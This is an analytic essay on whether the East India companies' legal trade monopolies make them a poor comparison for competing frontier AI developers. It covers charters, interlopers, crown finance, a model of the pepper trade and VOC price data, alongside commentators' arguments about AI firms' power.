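# The trade monopolies of chartered companies and competition in frontier AI

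## The comparison and the argument against it

Chartered companies were businesses that European states set up by special grant, or charter, mostly between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. The charter gave a company privileges, usually including the sole right among the state's subjects to trade with some distant region. Two of these companies, one English and one Dutch, later ruled territory in Asia. In recent years historians, lawyers and political scientists have compared chartered companies, the English one above all, with today's technology firms, including those that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). One objection is that the old companies had legal monopolies, whereas AI firms compete. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how much of the companies' power came from their monopolies, and on whether anything in AI has the same effect.

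The historian William Dalrymple (2026), in *Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo*, the Italian version of a New York Times essay, describes the history of the English East India Company as the rise of a private firm. The company began in London in 1600 with a monopoly on all English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, and it answered to its shareholders. It traded in spices and later in Indian textiles, and used force from its first voyage in 1601. Around the middle of the eighteenth century it began to conquer the richest provinces of the Mughal empire, which covered most of present-day India and all of Pakistan and Bangladesh. The British state took over its possessions and army in 1858.

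The Dutch East India Company, or VOC after its Dutch initials, followed the English one in 1602. The States General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic, merged several competing merchant ventures into one company and gave it the sole right to Dutch trade in much the same waters. It too had private shareholders and came to hold forts, troops and territory, mainly in what is now Indonesia.

A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that all three profess to work for the benefit of humanity. They also have private shareholders, directly or through a parent company. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker,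 2026), Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors.

Other firms publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib list Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen (the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba) among the providers. They put such models roughly six months behind the leaders.

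### Who draws the comparison, and on what grounds

Dalrymple criticizes large technology companies in general, and most of the evidence concerns their size and their control over things that others need. Around 1710 the VOC accounted for about 72% of the shipping that rounded the Cape of Good Hope, and in 1820 the English company controlled nearly three quarters of the tonnage between Europe and Asia. Dalrymple compares these figures with SpaceX's share of satellites put into orbit, which rose from under 10% in 2014 to about 75% in 2025. The essay also notes that the chipmaker Nvidia is worth more than $5 trillion, about as much as Germany's gross domestic product. That comparison is weak because market value is a stock of wealth, while gross domestic product is a year's output. The shipping and satellite shares are better matched, but they measure dominance rather than legal monopoly, and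 no law reserves satellite launches to SpaceX.

The rest of Dalrymple's case is political. According to the news site Common Dreams, which quotes the English text, about 40% of members of Parliament held shares in the company. The site also reports that Dalrymple draws a modern parallel with the US Army, which in June 2025 commissioned technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. Dalrymple concedes that technology firms have no armies. This part of the case does not depend on a monopoly, because a firm with five strong rivals can still pay for election campaigns and work closely with the military.

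*The Invisible Charter*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes frontier developers as private bodies that install "cognition infrastructure" in countries unable to audit, replicate or refuse it. This infrastructure includes interfaces through which other software calls a model, models embedded in products, and tools for adapting models to local uses. The paper compares this with the East India Company's shift from facilitating trade to governing. Its proposed mechanism, the "Dependency Erosion Pipeline", has three stages: a country comes to rely on the technology, the supplier gains the power to set norms, and the country loses what the paper calls cognitive sovereignty.

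Legal monopoly plays no part in that mechanism as the paper's abstract describes it, but competition could still affect it. A ministry that can switch suppliers within a month depends on AI but not on any one developer. The paper's remedies include interoperability and guarantees of exit, which suggests that it focuses on customers who cannot switch. A country that can choose among three foreign suppliers may also remain just as dependent on foreign suppliers as a group, because competition among them would help it bargain but would not give it the means to do without them.

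Gautam Mukunda, who writes on management for Bloomberg, grants in *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026), a column carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, that no company is monopolising AI yet, but he finds little comfort in this. He argues that the market values of AI companies make sense only if one of them ends up with a monopoly, and that this company might be the most powerful in history. If none does, he says, the companies will compete for power with each other and with the state, which could make the struggle more intense.

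The column's historical half is more about government than trade. It focuses on the company's courts, coinage and army, and on its right to collect Bengal's taxes. Mukunda puts the army at about 260,000 men and Dalrymple at more than 200,000, and both say it was about twice the size of Britain's. The company won the right to collect the taxes in 1765 and raised taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770. As present-day examples, Mukunda points to the executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind who sat with heads of government at a Group of Seven summit, and to a Democratic primary in New York on which AI billionaires spent more than $29 million.

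The first half of the dilemma depends on monopoly and on a disputable reading of share prices, since investors might also pay for a large part of a very large market. The second half doesn't depend on monopoly, but it shows less than Mukunda wants. Firms that compete for influence may check each other. In the New York race, AI firms and their executives backed different candidates, and the winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda answers that every politician has now seen how opposing the industry can hurt them. But an industry's power to frighten legislators is much weaker than one company's power to govern.

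Other writers base the comparison on the takeover of public functions. The political scientist Allison Stanger uses the term "AI Raj", after the name for British rule in India. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises the first version of her argument, which paired the East India Company's gradual colonisation of India with the rapid entry into American public life of DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led. Stanger's *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) turns to the AI developers themselves. It argues that the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and rewrites the terms of use at will, and that users cannot take their history with one system to a rival's. This last complaint is about switching costs, which can give a firm a hold over its customers even in a market with several sellers.

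In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a professor of law in Singapore, writes that technology companies may lack the East India Company's economic and military power but that their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. Ehrlich and Venkat make a narrower comparison in *CASI Deep Dive*. They discuss how both kinds of company took up science and education, which states had regarded as their own responsibility.

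*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a forum of six essays on technology billionaires, comes closest to making monopoly central to the comparison. It lists "monopolistic control" among the means by which these billionaires get round state authority, along with personal wealth and technical mastery. The term refers to dominance that firms won in the market, partly by using cheap borrowed money to grow before competitors could respond. Atal's introduction argues that the billionaires most resemble the old companies in wanting territory, and differ chiefly in working through the state instead of having private armies.

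None of these comparisons includes the claim that an AI developer holds anything like a charter, so pointing out that developers have no charters doesn't refute them. To count against the comparisons, the objection must be that exclusive rights made the chartered companies powerful and that AI has no substitute for those rights.

### Legal monopoly, market power and rent

"Monopoly" has several meanings in this debate. In a legal monopoly, the law allows only one seller in a market. A patent creates a limited legal monopoly because only the holder and its licensees may sell the invention until the patent expires.

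Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices higher, or quality lower, than competition would allow, whatever the cause. The only filling station on a long desert road has market power, even though anyone may legally build another.

Rent is income above what a firm would earn if rivals could enter freely. If a drug earns its maker $300 million a year but would earn $200 million if other firms could copy it, the rent is $100 million a year.

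A firm can have a legal monopoly, market power or rent without having the others. A patent on a machine that nobody wants is a legal monopoly that yields no rent. The East India Company's charter of 1600 shut other English merchants out of the Asian trade but could not keep Dutch ships away, so the legal monopoly did not determine how much market power the company had in Asia. Goldstein and Salib argue that an AI developer can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its newest model can do and no open-weight model can. They expect each such opportunity to be short. The developer would earn rent without a legal monopoly, but only until its followers caught up.

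### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the argument against the comparison runs as follows.

1. The chartered companies' power came from exclusive rights that the law gave them.
2. No AI developer has such a right, and several compete.
3. What one developer can do, others can soon do.
4. Nothing else keeps rivals out of AI as a charter kept them out of the Asian trade.

So the precedent of the chartered companies gives little reason to expect AI developers to gain comparable power.

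The conclusion is only about what the precedent supports, so a reader could accept it and still fear AI developers for reasons unrelated to the East India Company. The first premise is that power depended on monopoly. If that is false, the state of competition in AI is little evidence of whether something similar could happen again.

Goldstein and Salib make the closest published case for the other three premises, though their subject is antitrust law. They do not conclude that AI developers will be weak. They sketch a possible future in which developers have huge revenues but no monopoly power and very thin profit margins, and are still "immensely powerful". This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that someone can expect competition to last without expecting it to keep firms harmless.

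Historical evidence could count against the first premise. If interlopers, who traded in a company's territory without its permission, took much of the trade while the company's army and revenue kept growing, the exclusive right can hardly have been the main source of its strength. The Bengal taxes also matter because the right to collect them came from the Mughal emperor, not from the English charter. Evidence that these taxes paid for most of the conquest would weaken the premise, while evidence that trading profits paid for the forts and regiments that made taxation possible would support it. A company that held an exclusive right and never governed anyone would show that the right was not enough by itself, though it could still have been necessary.

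The legal half of the second premise would be false if a statute or licensing scheme let only one named firm train or sell advanced models. The other half, that firms compete, is harder to establish. The number of firms is a poor guide if they share owners or follow each other's prices. Goldstein and Salib separate direct evidence, such as what happens to prices after a merger, from predictions based on a market's cost structure. Prices that rose without any gain in quality, or customers who stayed with a plainly worse model because leaving was too difficult, would be direct evidence against the premise.

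The claim that others soon catch up can be measured by the capability lag, which is the time a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. A lag that grew from one generation of models to the next would count against the claim, and even a constant lag might. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) accepts that the top companies have stayed within a few months of each other. But Cotra argues that if AI speeds up AI research enormously, the same few months would mean a much larger difference in ability, perhaps large enough that no other system could defend against the leader's.

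Cotra adds that the leader might keep its best model for its own use. In that case, comparing products on sale would not show the gap. Developers have already held back strong models. Stanger notes that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model only to about 50 vetted partners.

The fourth premise rules out every effective barrier, so a single one would disprove it. Training might become so expensive that few firms could risk it, or users might become unable to leave, as Stanger fears. The barrier could also lie further up the supply chain. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a cloud company that favours its own models over those of competitors renting its machines, and describes the chip manufacturer TSMC as a monopoly. Signs of such a barrier would include capable developers with money and staff that could not get chips, or could get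 them only on a rival's terms. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave the markets for chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, so their case for competition among models does not settle whether a supplier could decide which developers can compete.

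## What the exclusive right was and how secure it was

The charters reserved a trade to one company, but English rulers did not always uphold that right. They licensed rivals to the East India Company, took the company's money to protect it from them, and in the 1690s sold the whole trade to another group of merchants. The objection to comparing these monopolies with frontier AI assumes that other merchants stayed out.

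### What the two charters granted

Elizabeth I granted the English East India Company its charter on 31 December 1600. The recipients were the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants, according to *East Indies*, in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial, a printed digest of government records. They could trade with the East Indies for fifteen years, and no other subject of the queen could go there without their licence. Unlicensed traders would forfeit their ships and cargoes, half to the queen and half to the company, and would be imprisoned until they signed a bond promising to pay £1,000 if they did it again. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart 2017) describes the area as running from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan, at the foot of South America, and containing much of the world's population.

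The queen could end the charter on two years' notice if it did not prove profitable to the crown and the realm, and she promised another fifteen years if it did. In 1609 her successor, James I, granted the company the whole trade forever, but he made an exception in case he or his heirs found the company unprofitable to the monarchy or the realm.

The Dutch charter of March 1602 united the companies that merchants had founded in Amsterdam, Zeeland, the towns near the Meuse and the ports of North Holland, with the agreement of the companies' directors. According to *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders, 2009), Amsterdam was to supply half of the investment, Zeeland a quarter and the other two groups an eighth each, and a board of seventeen was to run the united company. For twenty-one years, nobody else could sail from the Dutch Republic east of the Cape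 or through the Straits of Magellan, on pain of losing ship and cargo. Earlier companies could still use the permits they held if their ships left within four years.

Any resident of the republic could buy into the new company. The company paid 25,000 Flemish pounds for its privileges, and the States General put that money back into the business at their own risk, so the Dutch state shared in the monopoly's profits from the beginning. The English company refused its kings such a share in 1624 and again in 1628. It refused the first time because it thought a partnership with the king would end with the crown owning everything.

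### Seizures, bonds and lawsuits

Chartered companies had to enforce their monopolies against rival traders. *Parting Companies* (Pettigrew and Van Cleve, 2014) reconstructs how the East India Company did this, and how the Royal African Company enforced a similar right over English trade with West Africa, including the slave trade. Both could seize the ship and goods of an interloper, a trader who broke the monopoly. Until 1683 the East India Company had to take such seizures to the royal admiralty (maritime) courts, which usually sat without a jury and whose rulings the interloper could appeal. That year the crown let it set up its own courts, as the African Company already could.

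Stopping a ship in London was easier than catching it off India. When either company heard that a vessel was loading for its waters, it asked the admiralty to hold the ship until the owner posted a bond, which the owner would lose if the voyage broke the monopoly. The companies also sued for damages. Even so, well-connected interlopers regularly got through, with help from foreign companies, officials in Asia and Africa who wanted the trade, and customers who wanted lower prices.

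The crown's power to reserve a trade at all was legally disputed. In *The Case of Monopolies* of 1602, the judges held that a royal grant of the sole right to make playing cards in England was void. Overseas trade was different because the king controlled foreign affairs. The Statute of Monopolies of 1624 restricted such grants at home but exempted trading companies.

*East India Company v. Sandys* tested the exclusive right in the 1680s. Thomas Sandys had traded in the company's territory without permission. The company asked only for damages and kept its power to seize ships out of the case, since a senior judge had already called that power the weakest clause in its patent. The Court of King's Bench found for the company, rejecting the argument that Englishmen had a common-law right to trade freely overseas that overrode the king's control of foreign affairs. Chief Justice Jeffreys's opinion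 was printed in 1689 as *The Argument of the Lord Chief Justice*, and its full title records that the exclusive patent "is adjudged good". But Jeffreys did not defend the whole charter. As Pettigrew and Van Cleve point out, he remarked in court that it would be hard to uphold every power of forfeiture and imprisonment in it, and that the company's lawyers had framed the case to avoid the question. The company then sued many other traders, and forty-five people petitioned the king to pardon them for trading in breach of the charter.

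One of the forty-five, Jeffrey Nightingale, gave his name to *Nightingale v. Bridges*, the case that many historians regard as the end of such monopolies. It began in late 1689, after the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89 had replaced James II with William III and strengthened Parliament. The new chief justice was John Holt, who had argued in defence of the East India Company's charter a few years earlier. Nightingale and others sued over a ship that the Royal African Company had seized through its own court, and they won in the middle of 1690. W. Darrell Stump wrote in 1974 that the decision ended the crown's authority to enforce grants of exclusive trade, and Steve Pincus took a similar view in 2009.

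Pettigrew and Van Cleve think this makes far too much of the case. After the jury had settled the facts, the African Company's lawyers did not return to argue the law, so the court had to find for Nightingale. The surviving reports do not make clear on what ground it did so. Nightingale's own lawyer wrote that he was not challenging the charter itself. On this reading, Stump and Pincus attributed to Holt an argument that Nightingale's lawyer had only prepared. The case established that a company could not use its own court to take an English trader's property, and left the rest of the charter in force.

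The companies' behaviour afterwards fits this narrower reading. The African Company asked colonial customs officers to seize interlopers' cargoes under the navigation laws. In December 1689, while the case was running, it had told its agents in Jamaica that it would rather give up its share of the reward money than have its charter powers tested in court. The East India Company was bolder, and in the early 1690s it began issuing further commissions to its captains to seize English interlopers on the same day it learned that the judges had advised William that its charter was good in law. William, who was at war with France, wanted something in return, and his officials were bargaining with the company over the price of saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder.

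The courts still seriously weakened the African Company's monopoly. Holt later ruled, in *Dockwray v. Dickenson*, that even an order from the king could not make a seizure lawful. Once slave traders understood the ruling, independent merchants sent out nineteen slaving voyages in a year, compared with the African Company's eight. In 1698 Parliament opened the African trade to anyone who paid a duty on exports, but it preserved a monopoly in the trade with Asia. The two companies had held nearly identical legal powers since 1683, so the law alone can't explain why one kept its monopoly and the other lost it.

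### Licensed rivals and forced loans

Bogart's explanation is political and financial, and starts with events soon after the company was chartered. In 1604 James I gave Sir Edward Michelborne a licence to trade with China, Japan, Korea and Cambodia, which purported to override all earlier grants. Michelborne was one of the 216 people named in the company's original charter, and the king's Lord Treasurer was his patron. He took two ships to Asia and came home in 1606 having achieved little. The company got its perpetual charter in 1609, but in 1617 James used his position as king of Scotland to license a Scottish East India Company. The English company and the Levant Company, which held the English monopoly in the eastern Mediterranean, paid the Scottish company's promoters to give up the licence.

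Charles I went further and took a share in a rival syndicate. In 1635 he licensed the Courteen Association to trade at Goa, on the Malabar coast of India, and in China and Japan. Its promoters included the merchant William Courteen and a courtier who served in the king's bedchamber. The syndicate credited the king with £10,000 of stock and the secretary of state with £1,000. When the company protested, Charles replied that this was only a voyage of discovery, and that the company had no standing to complain because it had neglected to make discoveries itself. Two years later he extended the licence for five years. The association traded badly, but according to Bogart it cost the company a lot of money.

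In 1641 Charles was close to civil war with Parliament and short of cash. He forced the company to hand over its stock of pepper, worth £63,283, in return for a promise of repayment in four instalments. The company got back about £21,000 by the end of the decade and another £10,500 in the 1660s, but it never recovered the remaining half.

The company's exclusive right was no more secure after the king's defeat. In 1649 a group of interlopers called the Assada Adventurers offered the new republican government a loan of £4,000 in support of their application to trade, and the company offered £6,000. The government told the two to merge. Interlopers kept coming anyway, and when the company asked Oliver Cromwell to suppress them in 1651, he replied that he "neither could nor would attend to private matters". Cromwell granted the company a new charter in 1657, after it had lent the government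 £50,000, but a year later his son and successor licensed another independent trader.

The contest of the 1690s was much larger. The company had allied itself with the Tories and its opponents worked with the Whigs, the two parties then forming in Parliament. A syndicate led by a former director, Thomas Papillon, raised £180,000 in 1690 to influence Parliament. The company survived that attack and got a new charter in 1693. The House of Commons then resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade in the East Indies unless an act of Parliament forbade it. The resolution had no legal force, since neither the Lords nor the king accepted it, but it put the value of a royal charter in doubt. By 1695 the Commons was investigating claims that the company had spent more than £200,000 to influence the king and members of Parliament.

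In 1697 William needed money for the war. The company offered to lend £500,000 at 4% interest, and a syndicate of interlopers offered £2 million at 8% on condition that it got the exclusive trade. The government, which spent £7.9 million that year and raised only £3.3 million in taxes, accepted the syndicate's offer. An act of Parliament created a New East India Company with the sole right to the trade and let the old one continue only until September 1701.

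The old company campaigned for a merger and reached an agreement in 1701, when the Tories were back in power. The merger into the United Company was complete by 1709. Pettigrew and Van Cleve judge that most of the leading interlopers had always wanted a share of a closed trade rather than an open one. Once they held stock, they had every reason to want the monopoly enforced.

### Why the right was insecure, and what changed

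A monopoly was insecure if the ruler who promised it might soon fall or run out of money. When power changed hands, the new rulers had their own supporters to reward, and the company's ties to the old rulers became a liability. Bogart finds this pattern in the records of individual members of Parliament. Between 1690 and 1695, when the Tories had the majority, 59% of those who acted in the company's favour were Tories, compared with 24% of those who acted against it. Under the Whig majority that followed, only 23% of the company's defenders were Whigs, compared with 62% of its opponents. The numbers of members are small, but the percentages are consistent with the company losing its privileges under the Whigs and recovering them under the Tories.

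Weak public finance made the exclusive right less secure. In wartime, a government that could not raise taxes quickly or borrow widely turned to the few bodies with ready money. The East India Company was one of them, and the government made it pay by threatening to license a rival. Bogart's figures for some of the larger transactions show how regularly this happened.

| Date | What the company provided | What happened to the monopoly |
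|---|---|---|
| 1655 | £50,000 loan to the republican government | New charter in 1657. After 1660 the restored monarchy cancelled both the loan and the charter |
| Early 1660s | Gifts worth about £4,000 and a £10,000 loan to Charles II and his brother's household | New charter in 1662 |
| 1676 and 1678 | £150,000 in loans to Charles II | Charter of 1676 confirmed the trading privileges |
| Early 1680s | 10,000 guineas to Charles II, with a similar gift promised every New Year's Day | The king refused a rival syndicate that had raised £1 million |
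| By 1709 | £1.2 million loan without interest | Monopoly for at least eighteen years |
| 1730 | £200,000 payment, and lower interest on £3.2 million that the government owed it | Extended to at least 1769 |
| 1744 | £1 million loan at 3% | Extended to at least 1780 |

After 1744 Parliament left the company's trading privileges alone until the agreed term ended. It renewed them in 1781 and 1793 and kept to those terms too. Bogart credits two slow changes. First, by the 1750s the Whigs had held the Commons for more than thirty-five years and most Tories had accepted the ruling dynasty, so a change of ministers no longer threatened everything the previous ministers had granted. Second, the state had become much better at raising money. Tax revenue per head rose by over 60% between 1690 and 1750, and the government could sell a standard perpetual bond, the Three Percent Consol, to the public.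 It fought the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763 without forcing the company to lend it money.

The vote of 1730 suggests that allies in the majority party mattered less by then than they once had. Merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool proposed a new company that would control the trade but license others to take part for a fee. The old company had few such allies, since only 28% of its directors in the Commons were Whigs, compared with nearly half of all members. It still won by 223 votes to 138, though it also paid for the extension.

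The East India Company had to pay the government large sums even when its monopoly was secure. After it gained the taxes of Bengal, the government made it pay £400,000 a year from 1767, until it ran into financial trouble. In the negotiations before the 1781 renewal, the prime minister, Lord North, first asked for a loan of £2 million, then lowered this to £1.4 million and threatened to end the charter. He settled for a single payment of £400,000 and a share of profits above a set dividend, and the company never paid the £400,000 in full. By the time of these negotiations, the threat to withdraw the monopoly had lost much of its force, because more than sixty members of Parliament represented its interests and Britain needed the company's army to keep the French out of India.

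### How the monopoly ended

Pressure from manufacturers finally broke the monopoly. Manchester wanted to send cotton cloth to India cheaply, and Liverpool wanted the ships to leave from its own docks. In 1793 the two cities won only a promise that the company would carry 3,000 tons of British manufactures a year. By 1813 the northern economy had grown, the campaign was better organised, and Parliament received 130 petitions to open the trade. Several ministers had come to believe in free trade on principle. The government also had less revenue at stake, because customs on the company's goods other than tea, most of them from India, had fallen from about 4% of government revenue in 1790 to 0.2% in 1810.

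Chance also played a part in the company's loss of its monopoly on trade with India, which the act of 1813 opened to private merchants. In April 1812 the company was on good terms with Spencer Perceval's government, and 57% of the members of Parliament who represented its interests supported that government. A month later an assassin killed Perceval. After the autumn election the share supporting the government was 28%, and the company's charter came up for renewal that winter. Its share price fell by about 6% relative to the Bank of England's between the end of May 1812 and the end of March 1813. That is a modest fall for the loss of such an old privilege, though investors may have already expected part of the loss.

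Parliament let the company keep its monopoly of trade with China for another twenty years. Bogart attributes this partly to customs on tea, which had risen from 1.9% of government revenue in 1790 to 4.5% in 1810. That money was easier to collect from one importer than from many, and the state did not want to risk losing it. Tea revenue explains why the China monopoly was extended better than it explains why it ended in 1833. The Reform Act of 1832 had by then given Manchester its own seats in Parliament, which must have weakened the company's position. The company continued to govern India after losing both monopolies.

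### Smith's case for a temporary monopoly

Adam Smith had attacked the company's privilege long before, in *The Wealth of Nations*, first published in 1776, though he accepted some exclusive grants. He wrote that when merchants open a trade with a distant and dangerous country at their own expense, the state may reasonably give them a monopoly for some years. A limited monopoly is the simplest way to reward them for a costly experiment that will later benefit the public. Smith compared it to the rights the law gives to the inventor of a machine or the author of a book. When the term ends, he argued, the government should take over any forts, pay the company what they are worth, and open the trade to everyone.

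In Smith's view, a permanent monopoly taxes the rest of the nation twice, by raising the price of the goods and by shutting people out of a business that might have suited them. He thought shareholders gained little, because dividends seldom beat the ordinary rate of profit and often fell short of it. Most of the gain went to waste and fraud by the company's employees. Bogart's evidence shows that kings and ministers also took a good deal of the rent before it could reach shareholders.

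Smith's comparison with patents fits the English charter badly. The statute of 1624 allowed a patent on a new invention for at most fourteen years. The charter of 1600 covered every kind of trade across half the globe, and it stated that other English subjects had long since discovered many of the countries it covered. With renewals, it lasted more than two centuries. Smith also doubted that a large shareholding company could survive for long in foreign trade without a monopoly, so whenever a monopoly was due to expire, the company holding it would have the most to lose and would argue for an extension.

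An exclusive charter differs from a licence that anyone can get on stated terms. After 1698, a merchant who wanted to trade with West Africa had to pay a duty but did not need the Royal African Company's consent. Such a rule raises the cost of entry but does not limit the number of sellers, unless the conditions are so demanding that only one firm can meet them. A charter also differs from dominance won in a market, since no court will award a dominant firm damages merely because a competitor has entered.

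### What this does to the contrast with AI

Sandys lost in court just for trading where the East India Company had the exclusive right, but OpenAI can't sue DeepSeek just for training a competing model, or have customs officers seize that model.

For more than a century, the English company did not have the closed market that the objection assumes. It faced English rivals, several of them licensed by the king, and kept its position by lending money, making gifts and absorbing competitors. An AI developer could do versions of all these things without a charter. The difference between the company's position and today's competition in AI is therefore smaller than it would be if the company's trade had been fully closed.

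The merger of 1709 also shows that having several competing firms at one time does not guarantee later competition. London had two rival East India companies in 1700 and only one nine years later. The Dutch companies that competed in the 1590s had similarly merged into the VOC in 1602. The state backed both mergers, whereas a merger of two leading AI developers today would face review by competition authorities. That obstacle depends on governments continuing to want competition, and in 1602 and 1709 the governments concerned preferred a single strong company.

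The monopoly may still have been important to the company's rise. The English right became dependable around 1744, and the conquest of Bengal began in 1757. A defender of the objection could say that the company became a territorial power only once its monopoly was safe. The timing fits that reading, but it also fits the view that the company's army and the Mughal empire's troubles were the main causes.

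## Whether the companies' power came from the monopoly

Timing alone can't show whether the monopoly made the conquest of Bengal possible. Better evidence comes from comparing companies that had the same exclusive right but fared differently, or from following one company after it lost the right.

### Rival companies in Asia

The English and Dutch charters did not bind foreigners, just as an exclusive US licence would not bind a developer in China. Each company therefore had European rivals in Asia. Portuguese ships had used the route round the Cape since Vasco da Gama's voyage of 1498. The English and Dutch companies followed after 1600, a Danish company in 1616 and a French one in 1664. Smaller companies from Sweden and Ostend, in what is now Belgium, came later.

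*Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), which compares SpaceX with the East India companies, charts each national company's share of Cape shipping. The Portuguese share peaked in the 1570s, the Dutch in the 1710s, the French in the 1750s and the English in the 1820s. The English peak came after Parliament opened the India trade to private merchants in 1813, which counts against the first premise. But Marcuzzi and Terzi warn that their figure for the 1820s includes all British trade with Asia, so it overstates the company's own share. Dalrymple's similar figure for 1820 may need the same correction.

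Foreign competition was one reason for granting the charters. According to Marcuzzi and Terzi, England did not want to leave the spice trade to the Dutch, and the States General wanted to pool Dutch resources against Portugal and England. The companies then fought each other in Asia. VOC men killed English company employees at Ambon, in the spice islands. The VOC resisted a legal settlement for decades, although England and the Dutch Republic had common enemies in Europe.

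### A model of the pepper trade

*Mercantilism as Strategic Trade Policy* (Irwin, 1991) models the pepper trade around 1620 as a contest between two firms, the English company and the VOC. Pepper was the English company's main import and made up nearly 60% of the VOC's trade by value. Together the two companies carried about 80% of the pepper from the East Indies. Ships had to leave Asia within a sailing season of less than six months, so each company decided how much to send home without knowing what the other would send. The companies usually auctioned all their pepper when it arrived. They therefore competed by choosing how much to ship, and the price depended on the total.

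Irwin writes the price of pepper as *p = a − b(x + x\*)*, where *x* is the amount the English shipped and *x\** the amount the Dutch shipped. The constants *a* and *b* come from figures for 1622, when pepper sold in Europe for about £83 per thousand pounds in weight. The English company shipped 1.615 million pounds and the VOC 2.280 million, and each paid about £35 per thousand to buy and transport the pepper. No records show how buyers responded to prices, so Irwin assumes that a 1% rise in price would cut sales by 2%.

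The companies sold the same product at the same price, had the same costs, and held the same kind of exclusive right at home. Yet the Dutch shipped about 40% more. Irwin attributes the difference to how the VOC paid its directors. They had to own shares, so they received dividends, but the charter also gave them 1% of the sales from each returning voyage. They therefore had a reason to increase sales even where it reduced profit.

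In the model, the directors maximise *γ × profit + (1 − γ) × revenue*, where *γ* is the weight they put on profit. Because profit is revenue minus cost, this is the same as maximising *revenue − γ × cost*. The model reproduces the quantities of 1622 when *γ* is 0.4, so the directors treated a cost of £35 as if it were £14. They shipped more pepper than a firm interested only in profit would have. The English company had reason to respond by shipping less, since the extra Dutch pepper lowered the price.

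Irwin finds that this arrangement made the VOC more profitable. If its directors had aimed only at profit, Dutch profits would have been about 17% lower and English profits about 18% higher. The table gives his estimates for 1622 and three alternatives.

| Case | Price per thousand pounds in weight | Total shipped, in millions of pounds | English profit | Dutch profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual trade in 1622 | £83 | 3.9 | £77,500 | £109,500 |
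| VOC aims only at profit | £87 | 3.5 | £91,400 | £91,400 |
| The companies act as one cartel | £80 | 4.2 | £94,100 | £94,100 |
| Perfect competition | £35 | 8.4 | £0 | £0 |

Both companies had exclusive rights, so these cannot explain the Dutch lead. If Irwin is right, the advantage came from a different clause of the Dutch charter. But the table gives the first premise some support. The two companies' combined profit in 1622 was within 1% of what a perfect cartel would have earned, whereas perfect competition would have left them no profit. The charters kept out the other English and Dutch merchants who might have driven the price down to cost, although they gave neither company the European market to itself.

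English investors earned an average of about 25% a year in the first decade, roughly three times the rate of interest in London. Competition soon reduced these returns. Pepper prices in Europe fell by about a quarter between 1609 and 1626, and the stock that financed the English voyages of 1613 to 1620 returned a little over 7% a year. Irwin attributes part of the decline after 1615 to the Dutch. In 1619 the English and Dutch governments agreed to divide the spice trade and share the pepper equally, but the companies soon ignored the agreement.

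The 17% figure is less certain than these returns. Irwin inferred the weight of 0.4 from the quantities shipped. The model gives both companies the same costs, so any other Dutch advantage could be mistaken for the directors' interest in turnover. Financial History (2026) reports that the VOC had almost ten times as much capital as the English company, as well as better ships and captains. Irwin argues that the English could hire ships on the open market whenever they were short. Yet in the table, the two hostile companies shipped less pepper in 1622 than a cartel would have chosen. Buyers may have been less sensitive to price than Irwin assumed, or a shortage of money or ships may have held the trade back. Irwin also calls the standard method for modelling each firm's expectations about the other "awkward and somewhat arbitrary".

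Direct state support could have been worth more than the directors' incentives. In the model, a Dutch export subsidy would have raised the net national gain by about half, compared with a VOC that aimed only at profit. This assumes that England would not have retaliated, which Irwin thinks unlikely.

The English company's defeat by the Dutch in the spice islands turned out to help it. The defeat was part of the reason the company gradually left the islands from the mid-1620s and moved more of its business to India, which it eventually ruled. Cotton textiles later became a more profitable and faster-growing trade than spices, and by the end of the seventeenth century the English led the textile trade.

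### Spices and contested goods

The Dutch charter gave the VOC the same exclusive right over nutmeg as over tea. If that right had been the main source of its market power, the company should have had similar control over the prices of both.

De Zwart (2016), in *Globalization in the Early Modern Era*, used the VOC's archives to compare prices in Asia and Europe. De Zwart and Flynn, in *The Significance of Early Globalization*, summarise the results for sixteen products that made up more than 90% of the company's trade. Between 1600 and 1800, the gap between Asian and Amsterdam prices narrowed for ten products, widened for five and showed no clear trend for one. They measure the gap as a mark-up, which is the selling price divided by the purchase price. Irwin's figures for pepper in 1622, £83 in Europe and £19 in Asia, give a mark-up of more than 4.

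The price gap closed fastest for goods that the VOC bought in the competitive markets of India and China, where it had to pay the market price. For some of these goods, the gap narrowed by as much as 1% a year. By the end of the eighteenth century, the mark-up on textiles and tea was close to 1, which left little money to cover the voyage.

Pepper was an intermediate case. The VOC obtained it through special trading privileges, which local rulers sometimes gave in return for military support, but the company did not control all production. The gap narrowed, though less than for tea. Coffee and sugar came from land the company ruled, where it could set both the quantity and the price it paid. But in Europe it competed with coffee and sugar from elsewhere, and the price of sugar there fell so far that the gap could narrow despite the company's control over growers.

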